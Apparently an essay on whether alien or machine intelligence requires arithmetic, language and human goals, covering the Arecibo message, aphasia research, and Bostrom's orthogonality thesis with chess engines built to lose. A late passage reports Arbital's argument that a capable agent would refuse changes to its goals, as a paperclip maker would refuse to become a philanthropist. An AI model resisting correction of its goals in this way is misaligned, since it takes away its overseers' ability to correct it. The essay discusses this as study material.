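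Whiteson, who wrote *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025) with the cartoonist Andy Warner, uses Field's book to question the idea that aliens must have numbers. He told Carroll that numbers may be a shortcut that reflects how human brains work, and that aliens may have found something much more useful. He admits that Field's theory is neither beautiful nor very useful. Carroll agreed that people find it very hard to imagine doing without numbers, but he would still bet that aliens use them.

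Critics object that Field has reintroduced numbers as points. His space-time contains infinitely many points, which form a continuum like the real numbers, which include every fraction and every endless decimal. *Geometry, arithmetic and nominalism*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, mentions that Field shows how to model the whole numbers as an endless row of evenly spaced points, which do the job of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The philosopher Michael Resnik, in *Between Mathematics and Physics*, recalls doubting whether space-time points are concrete, physical things. Field replies that they are part of the physical world in a way that numbers are not, and that his space-time has no built-in unit of length.

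That dispute is about what exists, whereas the question about aliens is whether they could use Field's relations and never notice the endless fence. They might, since a species can have the materials for a concept without having the concept, but they would have to overlook something very useful. Field himself holds that mathematics shortens derivations, so a species that discovered numbers would get its answers sooner. His programme shows that one major theory can be stated without numbers, but it also gives a good reason to expect engineers to discover them.

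Number-free methods have worked in practice to a limited extent. Medieval masons laid out much of a cathedral with compasses and templates, although they could also count their stones and their wages. With compasses, a mason can check whether two lengths are equal without measuring either.

Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, give other examples of technology that people developed without the science behind it. Smiths made good swords with no theory of metals, bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone saw it under a microscope, and the Egyptians built pyramids without modern physics. Whiteson and Warner conclude that aliens might have advanced technology without science, though they think a species that understands physical laws is more likely to develop it. The pyramids don't show that technology can do without arithmetic, because Egyptian scribes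 were writing numbers in the hundreds of thousands well before the first pyramid was built. Bread and swords are better examples, but building a radio transmitter that can reach another star is surely more like building a pyramid than making either of those.

The book also adds four factors to the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate how many civilisations people might hear from. Johnston (2025), in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, lists the additions: whether a civilisation has science, whether we could communicate with it, whether it asks questions that mean anything to us, and whether its answers would help. Nobody knows the value of any of these. If each were a half, one civilisation in sixteen would pass all four.

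### The Arecibo message

In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message into space. It consisted of 1,679 bits, each a burst at one of two frequencies. The senders shared no language or code with whoever might receive it, so they tried to design a message that could be decoded from its contents alone.

They did this by choosing the message's length, 1,679 bits. That number is 23 × 73, and both factors are prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves), so the bits fit into only two rectangles, apart from a single long line. Arranged in 73 rows of 23, they form a picture that includes the numbers from one to ten, some chemistry, a human figure and a telescope, while 23 rows of 73 show nothing recognisable. With one more bit, the receiver would have had 38 rectangles to try, because 1,680 has many more divisors.

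The senders relied on the receiver to think of the prime factors of 1,679. A receiver who never thinks of them would see only a string of bits. The two factors only hint at arranging the bits in rows, and *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that nothing obliges anyone to do so, since the bits could also go in a spiral or fill a three-dimensional block.

A message length that is the product of two primes is a fairly weak sign of intelligence. According to *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023), the reasoning was that receivers who could not find the picture would still see that the length had some mathematical meaning and was unlikely to be random. But 2,625 of the numbers below 10,000 are the product of two primes, so more than a quarter of random lengths in that range would have the same property.

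The scheme has remained popular. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes a practice message of 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757. One page of it teaches counting and another lists the first 757 primes. The Cosmic Call messages of 1999 and 2003 used pages of 127 by 127 bits. However, Whyte notes that their designers chose a product of primes largely because they liked it, and that they added other marks to show where the lines begin.

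A receiver could find the Arecibo picture without thinking of primes, by trying many row lengths and looking for the one that gives the most orderly result. A vertical line in the picture puts a mark at every 23rd place in the string. If the rows are 22 bits long, each mark lands one column further along than the one above, and the line leans. If the row length is very different, the line breaks up.

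*Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) measures how much of a pattern's description captures structure and how much is noise. The Arecibo message scored highest when arranged in 73 rows of 23 bits. The second-highest score came from 77 rows of 22, with 15 random bits filling out the last row. In that arrangement, the human figure leans to the left but is still partly recognisable.

Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, looked instead for the width at which a short program could produce the pattern. Their estimates draw on the output of many small machines, so the method partly resembles Minsky's search. They tried every width from 10 to 100. The raw estimate gave a width of 11. After they corrected for the different shapes of the rectangles, it gave 23, and a comparison with 199 shuffled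 versions of the message showed that so clear a result would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. They knew in advance that the right answer was 23, so the result tests the method but doesn't show that a stranger would succeed.

A receiver might not have to count. Someone could copy the signal onto a strip of paper, one square for each bit, and wind it round thicker and thicker poles. When the pole is 23 squares around, the vertical lines in the picture appear. The senders were aiming at people who think of prime factors, but a patient receiver who had never heard of them could also find the picture.

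Understanding the picture is much harder. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* notes that the picture depends almost completely on human visual conventions, and Whyte doubts that its sketch of DNA's chemistry would mean much even to other humans. Whiteson once showed some physics graduate students the Pioneer plaque, a metal plate that NASA sent into space with a drawing of two people and a code based on the hydrogen atom. Although they were the same species as its designers, they had made no progress on what it meant after an hour.

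### Mathematics as a language

Other proposals would teach a language step by step, beginning with sums. In *Mathematics for aliens*, Wilson (2004) describes how this works in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. The aliens first attract attention with a list of primes. They then send the equivalent of "2 + 3 = 5 TRUE" and "2 + 3 = 4 FALSE", so that a reader can work out the signs for plus, equals, true and false.

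The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin (2001), in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, doubts that a message can teach its receiver how to interpret it. The receiver would have to know that the signal is a message, that its opening explains the rest, and what the opening is about. The receiver would need further instructions to interpret any instructions on these points.

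This warning is fair, but it goes too far if it means that nobody can ever get started. A hundred different sums leave very few sensible readings of the plus sign, and people have deciphered some scripts that nobody alive could read, though usually with help from a related language or a translation. Moving beyond arithmetic is harder, because a stranger can learn more arithmetic from sums but can't learn from them which symbol means water.

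De Bruin also asks whether the aliens would know the sums at all. A sum, like the Pythagorean theorem, can be true even on a planet where no one has thought of it. De Bruin says we can talk to aliens through mathematics only if they have it too, and that whether they do depends on how they live. He follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who connected multiplication with practices such as sharing out nuts, and imagined people who sell timber by the area a pile covers, regardless of its height.

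The timber sellers are a strange and not obviously helpful example. They price logs differently from us, charging more for the same logs when somebody spreads them out, but they could calculate the area just as we do. De Bruin accepts that such stories tend to need more and more changes before they make sense, and that they may only suggest a different culture without really describing one. The example of the nuts is more useful. If sharing led people to arithmetic, creatures that never share or store anything have one less reason to invent it, though it is hard to see how they would build a radio telescope.

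Whyte imagines alien species much more like us, with our bodies, our institutions and our kind of science, whose mathematicians happen to have made different choices. Her argument uses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of *open texture*. A concept has open texture if an unexpected case could arise that its meaning does not settle. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size. The meaning of "cat" does not determine whether the word still applies, so we would have to decide.

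The definition of "prime number" once had a gap of this kind. Euclid defined a prime as a number "measured by an unit alone", which leaves it unclear whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians eventually excluded 1, largely for convenience. Each whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way; 6, for example, is only 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 6 would also be 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem would need an awkward exception. The modern definition became universal only in the early twentieth century.

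In one of Whyte's fables, the people of Twin-Prime Earth become fascinated early on by pairs of primes that are two apart, such as 11 and 13, or 17 and 19. They name these numbers, prove that the pairs never run out, and teach the proof to every engineer. Later they notice other numbers that are divisible only by 1 and themselves but have no twin, and they vote to keep the word "prime" for the twins. When the Arecibo message arrives, they don't recognize 1,679, which is 23 × 73, as a product of two primes. They count 73 as prime because 71 is its twin, but 23 has no twin, since 21 is 3 × 7 and 25 is 5 × 5. They could easily factor 1,679, but they see no reason to, and they may take the signal for noise.

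Whyte claims only that this history is possible, and it is, but it seems unlikely to last. Twin primes alone are poor building blocks, because even 14 (2 × 7) needs 2, which is not a twin prime. Mathematicians who wanted to break numbers down would soon need a word for all the primes. The Twin-Prime Earthlings might also try rows of different lengths.

The fable is worrying for people who design messages, but it doesn't undermine Minsky's argument. Twin-Prime Earth's history changed which numbers get a special name but not the results of arithmetic, so everyone there agrees that 23 × 73 is 1,679.

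### Which species we would hear from

Even if many intelligent species have no arithmetic, we may never hear from them. Astronomers can only detect a species that sends something they can pick up, and some kinds of mind are more likely to do that than others.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 1,000 intelligent species and half of them are numerate. Suppose also that a numerate species is 20 times likelier to build a transmitter, with a 20 per cent chance against 1 per cent. Then 100 of the numerate species build one, and so do 5 of the others. Of the 105 species that we could hear from, about 95 per cent are numerate. In general,

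share of transmitting species that are numerate = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

- p is the proportion of all intelligent species that are numerate.
- k is how many times likelier a numerate species is to build a transmitter.

With the same k of 20, if only one species in ten were numerate, numerate species would still make up about 69 per cent of the species we heard from. If a species without numbers could never build a transmitter, every signal would come from a numerate species, even if only one species in a million were numerate.

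Only species with suitable equipment can receive a message from us, and they probably have arithmetic too, which is encouraging for anyone composing one. But it also means that detecting many signals containing prime numbers would provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence requires arithmetic. Whiteson similarly remarks to Carroll that we are more likely to discover aliens who are like us. De Bruin calls the search for extraterrestrial intelligence "a search for extraterrestrial human beings".

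The selection favors only abilities that help to build a transmitter. An engineer has to measure, multiply and keep track of parts, but can build an equally good antenna without having thought about prime numbers. A message that opens with simple sums is therefore more likely to be understood than one whose layout depends on the receiver factoring 1,679.

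## Intelligence without language

Engineers usually learn to build antennas from what other people say or write. Whether they also need language to think about antennas is a separate question. The New York Times (2024) recounts that Plato called thought "a silent inner conversation of the soul with itself", and that the linguist Noam Chomsky predicted that people who lost most of their language would lose much of their thought too.

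People who argue about this often use "language" for different things:

- Signalling is any call, scent or gesture by which one creature affects another, such as a monkey's alarm call.
- A public language is a full language that a community shares, such as Spanish or American Sign Language.
- Inner speech is silent talking to oneself in a public language.
- A language of thought is a system of internal symbols that a mind combines into structured thoughts. Nobody need ever speak it, and a creature could have one without having anyone to talk to.

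Almost every living thing signals, including bacteria, so arguments about intelligence are rarely about signalling. Plato's remark is about inner speech, while studies of brain damage mostly test whether thinking needs a public language. Thoughts, like sentences, have parts that a mind can rearrange, which is why the idea of a language of thought appeals to people. For example, someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Melodies and computer programs also have structured parts, as Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, so this resemblance doesn't mean that people think in a natural language such as English.

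### Adults who lost their grammar

A stroke or other injury to the left side of the brain can destroy much of a person's language, a condition known as aphasia. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. The men heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. They did no better than chance.

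Subtraction poses a similar difficulty, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. Each man solved 35 to 40 of 40 such problems. The men could also often handle brackets, which put one calculation inside another, much as a sentence can contain a clause within a clause. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. Each man solved 43 to 52 of 64 bracket problems, and the three together made only seven mistakes by working from left to right.

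They probably did not do these sums in inner speech. S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, could write the correct word for a small number of counters only 14 per cent of the time, but he always wrote the correct digits. If he had been calculating in words, his answers should have been full of mistakes. The men could still calculate after losing grammar, but they had digits to calculate in. Digits, like words, are public symbols, and the men had learned them long before their brain damage.

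S.A. and P.R. later took part in a study of how people work out who is doing what to whom, an ability that seems closer to language. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, showed them line drawings, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer, and asked whether each scene was plausible. S.A. was right 91 per cent of the time and P.R. 85 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for people of a similar age without brain damage. When asked whether a sentence matched each drawing, S.A. scored 61 per cent and P.R. 46 per cent. The comparison group scored 98 per cent on this task, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

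Ivanova and colleagues also scanned the brains of 21 healthy adults. Their language areas responded when they judged whether the drawings were plausible, though less than when they judged sentences. S.A. and P.R. had lost most of those areas but could still do the task fairly well. Perhaps healthy people tend to describe a scene to themselves even when they don't need to.

Kean and colleagues extended the work to logic. In one task, people saw the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to find the rule, which might be to copy the last number to the front. They could then test their guess on another list. In a second task, people in a brain scanner judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." This is harder than an argument that starts from the block being large, but both require reading, so comparing them isolates the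 deduction. The language areas showed little or no extra response to the harder arguments. S.A., by then 78, and G.S., another man with severe aphasia, could not reliably understand sentences, but they scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of visual patterns.

S.A. took part in all three studies, which together tested only four people with aphasia. One person is enough to show that an ability can survive without grammar, so the small sample is a lesser concern than the doubt about how much language these men had lost.

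### Communication or thought?

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) uses results like these as part of its argument that people use language mainly to communicate. It also discusses people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who often have an intellectual disability but can still build and understand sentences. Being able to use language therefore does not guarantee good reasoning.

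Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the design of languages. Common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Many words are ambiguous, which lets speakers reuse short words and leave listeners to work out the meaning from context. Ambiguity would be odd in a system for thinking, because someone who thinks about going to the bank already knows whether they mean the riverbank or the building.

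Word order fits the same pattern. Sentences are easier to follow when related words are close together. One can measure this by adding up the steps from each word to the word it belongs with. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the total is 13 in English order. It is 15 in Japanese order, which puts verbs after their objects and words like "to" after their nouns. Mixing the English and Japanese rules gives totals of 20 or 22, and few languages mix them.

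Ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that thoughts are simply sentences, since a thought can be more definite than the sentence that expresses it. The evidence from word order is weaker, because short distances between related words would also help people who talk only to themselves, and even a tool that evolved for conversation could be useful for reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues also go too far in calling the language areas "largely 'silent'" during every kind of thought tested so far, including judgements about events. Ivanova and colleagues, Fedorenko among them, had found that those areas responded to drawings of events.

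Watumull replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language is not "for" anything. In this view, it creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves, although it is also a powerful means of talking to others. The dispute may be partly about words. If "language" means whatever system puts thoughts together, nobody can think without it, but only by definition. S.A. could then never be a counterexample, because his ability to reason would count as proof that he still had language.

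### Patients who reason badly

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) studied much larger groups and came to a different conclusion in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*. In one experiment, 81 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Each card shows one to four coloured shapes. The person has to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" after each card. The examiner later changes the rule without warning.

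The 35 people without aphasia completed an average of 4.4 sorts out of six, and the 46 with aphasia completed 2.6. Those who understood speech better tended to sort better. None of the seven people with types of aphasia that severely affect comprehension completed more than one sort.

Baldo and colleagues argue that studies like Varley's tested the wrong patients. S.A. had lost his grammar, but he could match 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, and someone who understands that many words may still have inner speech. Baldo and colleagues would rather test people who can neither understand simple words nor say anything meaningful. People with Wernicke's aphasia often fit this description, since they may speak fluently but make little sense.

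This is a fair objection to the claim that S.A. reasons without language. It does not affect the narrower conclusion, which Baldo and colleagues accept, that reasoning can survive without grammar.

Studying stroke patients brings a different problem, because a stroke rarely damages only the language areas. In the card-sorting experiment, the damaged region averaged 126 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 35 in people without it. Baldo and colleagues corrected for the size of the damage, but its location also matters because, as Fedorenko and colleagues note, some areas that support reasoning lie close to the language areas, so one stroke can easily damage both.

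Losing a concept could also harm both language and reasoning. In *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, Gainotti (2021) reviews decades of studies in which people with aphasia did badly on nonverbal tasks, such as choosing colours for drawings of familiar objects. Gainotti and colleagues suspected that these failures were more closely linked to losing word meanings than to difficulty with speech sounds. But someone who no longer knows what a banana is will struggle to understand the word "banana" and may also colour a drawing of one blue. The lost concept would explain both mistakes, so the lost word may not have caused either.

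Baldo and colleagues searched their records for people with severe comprehension problems who could still reason well, but found none on the card-sorting test. On another test, in which people put pictures in order to tell a story, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent, while stroke patients without aphasia averaged 61. This is one person's score on one test, but if it holds up, it is the kind of case Baldo and colleagues said would matter most.

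The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports difficult reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it. They cite experiments in which repeating irrelevant syllables impaired healthy people's reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm did. They also quote the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who had a stroke and later described a "dramatic silence" inside her head. She found it harder to reason but could still think in pictures.

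Healthy people also differ in how much they silently talk to themselves. The commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice* disputes the conclusion of a 2024 study by Nedergaard and Lupyan that some people have no inner speech. In the study, people who reported little inner speech were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. Both tasks are about language, so a person could be bad at them and still be good at practical work such as repairing pumps.

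### People and animals without a language

All the people with aphasia grew up with a language. Young points out that Varley's results therefore don't rule out that people need language to *learn* mathematics. Reasoning might also need language while it develops, but not afterwards.

Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32, when doctors fitted her with hearing aids. Before that, she did household chores, looked after younger siblings, and communicated by pointing and miming. She later learned many words but very little grammar.

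Chelsea was at least average at spotting what was missing from a picture and at assembling jigsaw puzzles, but she did badly at arranging pictures into a story. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that only required completing a pattern, but just 20 per cent of those that required working out how several changes were related.

Chelsea had also never been to school. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but some tests probably depend on schooling more than others. Putting the panels of a comic strip in order, for example, is easier for someone who has read comics. Her results make it plausible that language helps abstract reasoning to develop, but we can't separate its effect from that of books and lessons in a single case.

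Fedorenko and colleagues are more optimistic about deaf people who grow up without language. They accept that the lack of language does harm and delays some kinds of reasoning, but note that such people can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes. The Nicaraguan homesigners, who held jobs and did well at mental rotation, support this view. But the homesigners and Chelsea lived among people who could talk and who had organised the world around them, so animals are a cleaner test of intelligence without language.

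In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call published an experiment with 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. He hid food in one of two cups. When he shook the cup with the food, it rattled, and the apes tended to choose it. On other trials he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. The apes, as a group, tended to choose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard any food there.

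Call tested whether the apes simply liked noisy cups or disliked cups that moved silently, and found no sign of either. He also found no sign that they had learned the answer during the experiment. They seem to have understood that food makes a shaken cup rattle. Choosing the other cup when the shaken one was silent resembles the argument "it is in this cup or that one, and it isn't in this one, so it is in that one". But an ape could also make this choice by becoming less confident that the silent cup held food, without having any internal symbol for "or" or "not".

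In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues tested planning in New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild. A crow had to use one tool to get a second, then use that one to get food. The crow could not see one stage of the problem from another, and some of the equipment was a distraction. The crows solved these problems, so they had apparently kept in mind which tools were where and what each was for. They had practised the separate steps beforehand, but still had to choose the right steps and combine them.

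Apes and crows have some intelligence by Legg and Hutter's broad definition, though they have no public language and presumably no inner speech. They fall far short of Minsky's standard of building spaceships. Nobody has shown an ape or a crow carrying out a plan with dozens of steps that depend on one another, or working out a general theory of why its tools work.

Symbols may help apes do more. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which chimpanzees with language training solved problems better than chimpanzees without it, probably because they had learned a token for an abstract relation. For example, a chimpanzee with a token that means "same" could apply it to a pair of matching cups and again to a pair of matching shoes. To see what the pairs have in common, it would then need only to notice that both got the same token. This advantage requires only a few labels and no grammar, so it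 is weak evidence that reasoning needs a full public language.

### Thoughts inside thoughts

A crow that fetches a stick to reach a stone, which it needs to reach some meat, is doing one task as part of another. Minsky thought that general intelligence depends on being able to nest one task or thought inside another without limit. He called this ability "clause-structures", after the way a sentence can contain another sentence. A mind that has it can use any thought as a single part of a new one, as when "the bridge is weak" becomes part of "Ana doubts that the bridge is weak".

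A mind that can combine its ideas can think many more thoughts with the same few ideas. Suppose it has an idea of each of ten people and an idea of one person trusting another. It can form 10 × 10 = 100 thoughts about who trusts whom, counting people who trust themselves. If it also has the idea of a person doubting a thought, it can form 1,000 thoughts in which someone doubts one of those 100, then 10,000 in which someone doubts one of those 1,000, and so on without end.

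Minsky argued that aliens without such structures could not think about the products of their own thinking. Their skills might be excellent but would be rigid, and they would lack general intelligence.

Even if he is right, the argument supports a language of thought, not a public language. Minsky used grammar mainly as a clue to thinking, which he felt nobody understood well enough to discuss directly. In his view, sentences contain other sentences because thoughts contain other thoughts, and thoughts could do that in a creature that never communicated. This fits well with Varley's patients, who could handle a calculation inside a calculation when they could no longer understand a simple sentence.

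The claim that the nesting must be unlimited is less convincing. People soon get lost in sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", although the grammar is correct. They cope with deeper structures by writing them down or by giving a complicated idea a short name. A mind that could nest thoughts two or three deep, and had some way to store and label the results, might do everything people do. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question whether human thinking even uses symbols of this sort, or relies on patterns of neural activity that don't divide into symbols, or on some mixture.

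### Passing knowledge on

A public language may matter more for what a species can learn over a thousand years than for what one creature can work out in an afternoon. Fedorenko and colleagues think that language transformed humanity by letting each generation pass on what it had learned, and that humans would probably not have been so successful without it. In 1968 the mathematician Solomon Golomb applied similar reasoning to aliens, arguing that anyone who builds a radio transmitter must rely on knowledge that many earlier generations collected.

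A simple model shows why it matters how well knowledge survives. Suppose that each generation makes the same amount of new discoveries, a, and loses a fraction f of what the previous generation knew. Knowledge grows until the losses cancel out the gains, which happens when the total, K, satisfies

K = a / f

If young animals learn by watching their elders and 20 per cent of the knowledge is lost with each generation, the group's knowledge never exceeds five generations' worth of discoveries. If speech and writing cut the loss to 1 per cent, the limit rises to 100 generations' worth. These figures are invented, and in reality one discovery often leads to another, which would probably make the difference larger.

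An apprentice can learn some skills, such as tying a knot or baking bread, largely by watching and copying someone. It is much harder to show someone, without language, what happened in a drought 60 years ago or why a particular antenna failed.

A solitary creature that lived for a million years would not need to pass anything on, but it could still forget. The same formula applies, with centuries in place of generations. If the creature forgot 20 per cent of what it knew every century, it would never know more than five centuries' worth of discoveries.

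The creature could get round this with a very good memory, or by keeping notes. However, notes that could record any new discovery would need symbols and rules for combining them, which are what make a public language so expressive, even if nobody else read the notes. Working alone at human speed, the creature would also need a thousand years to do what a thousand engineers can do in one, with nobody to point out its mistakes.

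A long-lived solitary mind could perhaps do without a public language, and a built mind might copy its memories directly into its successor. But for creatures that evolve and die as animals do on Earth, it is hard to think of a substitute for public language that would let them develop radio. The aliens that astronomers could hear from therefore probably have a public language, even if intelligence in general does not require one.

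### Alien grammar

Whether people could learn an alien language depends partly on its grammar. Chomsky proposed that humans are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that all human languages follow, and that this is why children learn to talk so easily. In a 1983 interview with the magazine *Omni*, he said that an alien language would most probably break those principles. People could not then pick it up the way children pick up a human language, and linguists would have to work it out slowly, as scientists do with a complicated part of nature.

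Two papers came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018, at a workshop organised by METI, a San Francisco group that studies how to send messages to aliens. According to Air & Space Magazine's *How to Communicate with Aliens*, teams led by the linguists Jeffrey Punske and Ian Roberts argued that universal grammar should extend to extraterrestrial languages, especially in syntax, the rules for combining words. Chomsky was one of Roberts's co-authors, so he had apparently become more hopeful.

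Whether other intelligent species would share our grammar depends largely on why human languages resemble one another. If universal grammar is an accident of human evolution, like having five fingers, there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. If it is instead the simplest way to build unlimited sentences from a limited number of parts, Minsky's sparseness principle suggests that other species would find it too. The known languages can't settle this, because they all belong to one species and would resemble one another under either explanation.

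At the same workshop, Gonzalo Munevar was more pessimistic, suggesting that aliens with different brains might perceive and think about the universe in ways that humans could never understand. Air & Space Magazine sympathises with this view because people still don't fully understand dolphins, which are much more closely related to us than any alien would be. This problem concerns meaning, however, and two languages could have the same grammar and still describe the world very differently.

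Some features of grammar are also more likely to be universal than others. Any species that expresses unlimited meanings needs a way to combine symbols, and putting one phrase inside another is a simple one. People probably keep related words close together because human memory is limited. Aliens who could hold a thousand words in mind might put a verb at the start of a speech and its object at the end. A human linguist could match them up from a transcript, and might find the underlying rules quite familiar. But no human child could learn to speak the language, so Chomsky's earlier prediction could be correct even if the workshop papers are right about syntax.

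## Intelligence with non-human goals

A linguist who could read everything aliens wrote might still not understand what they wanted. People tend to assume that other beings want what people want. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, and Yudkowsky remarks that the artists probably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom (2012) quotes this remark in *The Superintelligent Will* and adds that a machine's goals could be much stranger than an alien's. Aliens that evolved would probably care about food, injury, predators and reproduction, but a machine need not care about any of these for its own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

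Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, so a mind's position on one does not determine its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His definition leaves out good sense about which ends are worth pursuing, which the everyday word often includes.

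The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions. Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took twenty years to look up would cripple any agent that had it. Very simple minds also can't have very complicated goals.

### Possible, buildable and common

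People who argue about the thesis often have different claims in mind:

- An intelligent agent with almost any final goal is possible.
- Somebody could actually build such an agent.
- Among the minds that will exist, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He says in a footnote that this doesn't mean anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. Armstrong also argues, less confidently, that people who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could give it a very wide range of goals.

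The claim about correlation is much stronger. As with minds that lack arithmetic, showing that a mind is possible does not show that it is common. A highly intelligent mind devoted to paperclips could be possible even if nearly all such intelligent minds cared about something else. The thesis's name probably adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom expects some goals to be easier to produce than others, and thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values.

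### A chess program that tries to lose

Skill and aim are easy to separate in a chess program. The program searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and scores each position it has reached. A score of +3 means the program is ahead by about the value of three pawns. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply with the lowest score.

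Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in front of every score and changes nothing else. Here is a tiny search with two moves and two replies to each:

| Move | Reply | Ordinary score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | +5 | −5 |
| A | Second | +1 | −1 |
| B | First | +3 | −3 |
| B | Second | −4 | +4 |

The ordinary program chooses A because the worst outcome there leaves it one pawn ahead, whereas B could leave it four behind. For the reversed program, the worst result is −5 after A and −3 after B, so it chooses B. The reversed program looks just as far ahead as the ordinary one, but it is trying to lose.

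People have built chess programs designed to lose. In the forum thread *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, a chess enthusiast recalls that the developer of the engine Andscacs once inverted its scoring and renamed it Andworst. The enthusiast tried to draw against it and couldn't, because it always lost. WorstFish, a program on the chess site Lichess, instead uses the engine Stockfish 14 to judge every legal move and then plays the worst one. Its maker challenges people to try to lose to it.

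These programs show that skill at search does not determine what the search is for. Chess is a narrow task, however, and a broader intelligence might not work the same way. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited, addresses this with an example about people. Suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could easily work out how to make a lot of them, and we would still make sure to eat. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same practical problems, and it is hard to see why it would solve them any worse. Armstrong adds that anyone who thinks such a mind is impossible must also think that a determined society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources.

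Arbital also describes a strong form of the thesis, in which pursuing a goal is only as hard as the goal itself. Making paperclips is fairly easy, so an agent could do it without any peculiar flaw in its reasoning. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because that is impossible.

But the losing programs show that changing a program's goal can make its rules of thumb less reliable. Giving away the queen is a good way to lose to someone who wants to win, but it works badly against someone who also wants to lose, because a player with hardly any pieces can't force the opponent to do anything. A contributor to the forum thread suggests it is better to give a check that the opponent can block only by delivering checkmate. Chess problemists call this a selfmate, and the player who forces it usually needs strong pieces. So Andworst's search still works after the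 goal changes, but it can no longer rely on the rule of thumb that having fewer pieces means being closer to losing. A programmer who wanted it to lose to opponents that are also trying to lose would have to find new rules.

A chess program also can't rewrite its own scoring, so we can't learn from it whether a mind that could change its goals would keep them. Arbital argues that such a mind would. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. A clever paperclip maker would likewise refuse to become a philanthropist, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

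In the comments on the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano is more doubtful. He calls 99 per cent confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if it means that agents with any goal can be equally efficient. He suggests that systems whose only goal is to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage. He also thinks human values are more likely than the goal of making paperclips to be incompatible with very high intelligence, which would be a problem for people who hope to build kind machines.

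### Moral knowledge

A different doubt is whether a very intelligent agent could fail to notice that its goal was a bad one. The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström:

- There are objective moral truths.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
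- Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would have some motivation to act morally.

These premises have considerable support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards a link between moral judgement and motivation. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject the link.

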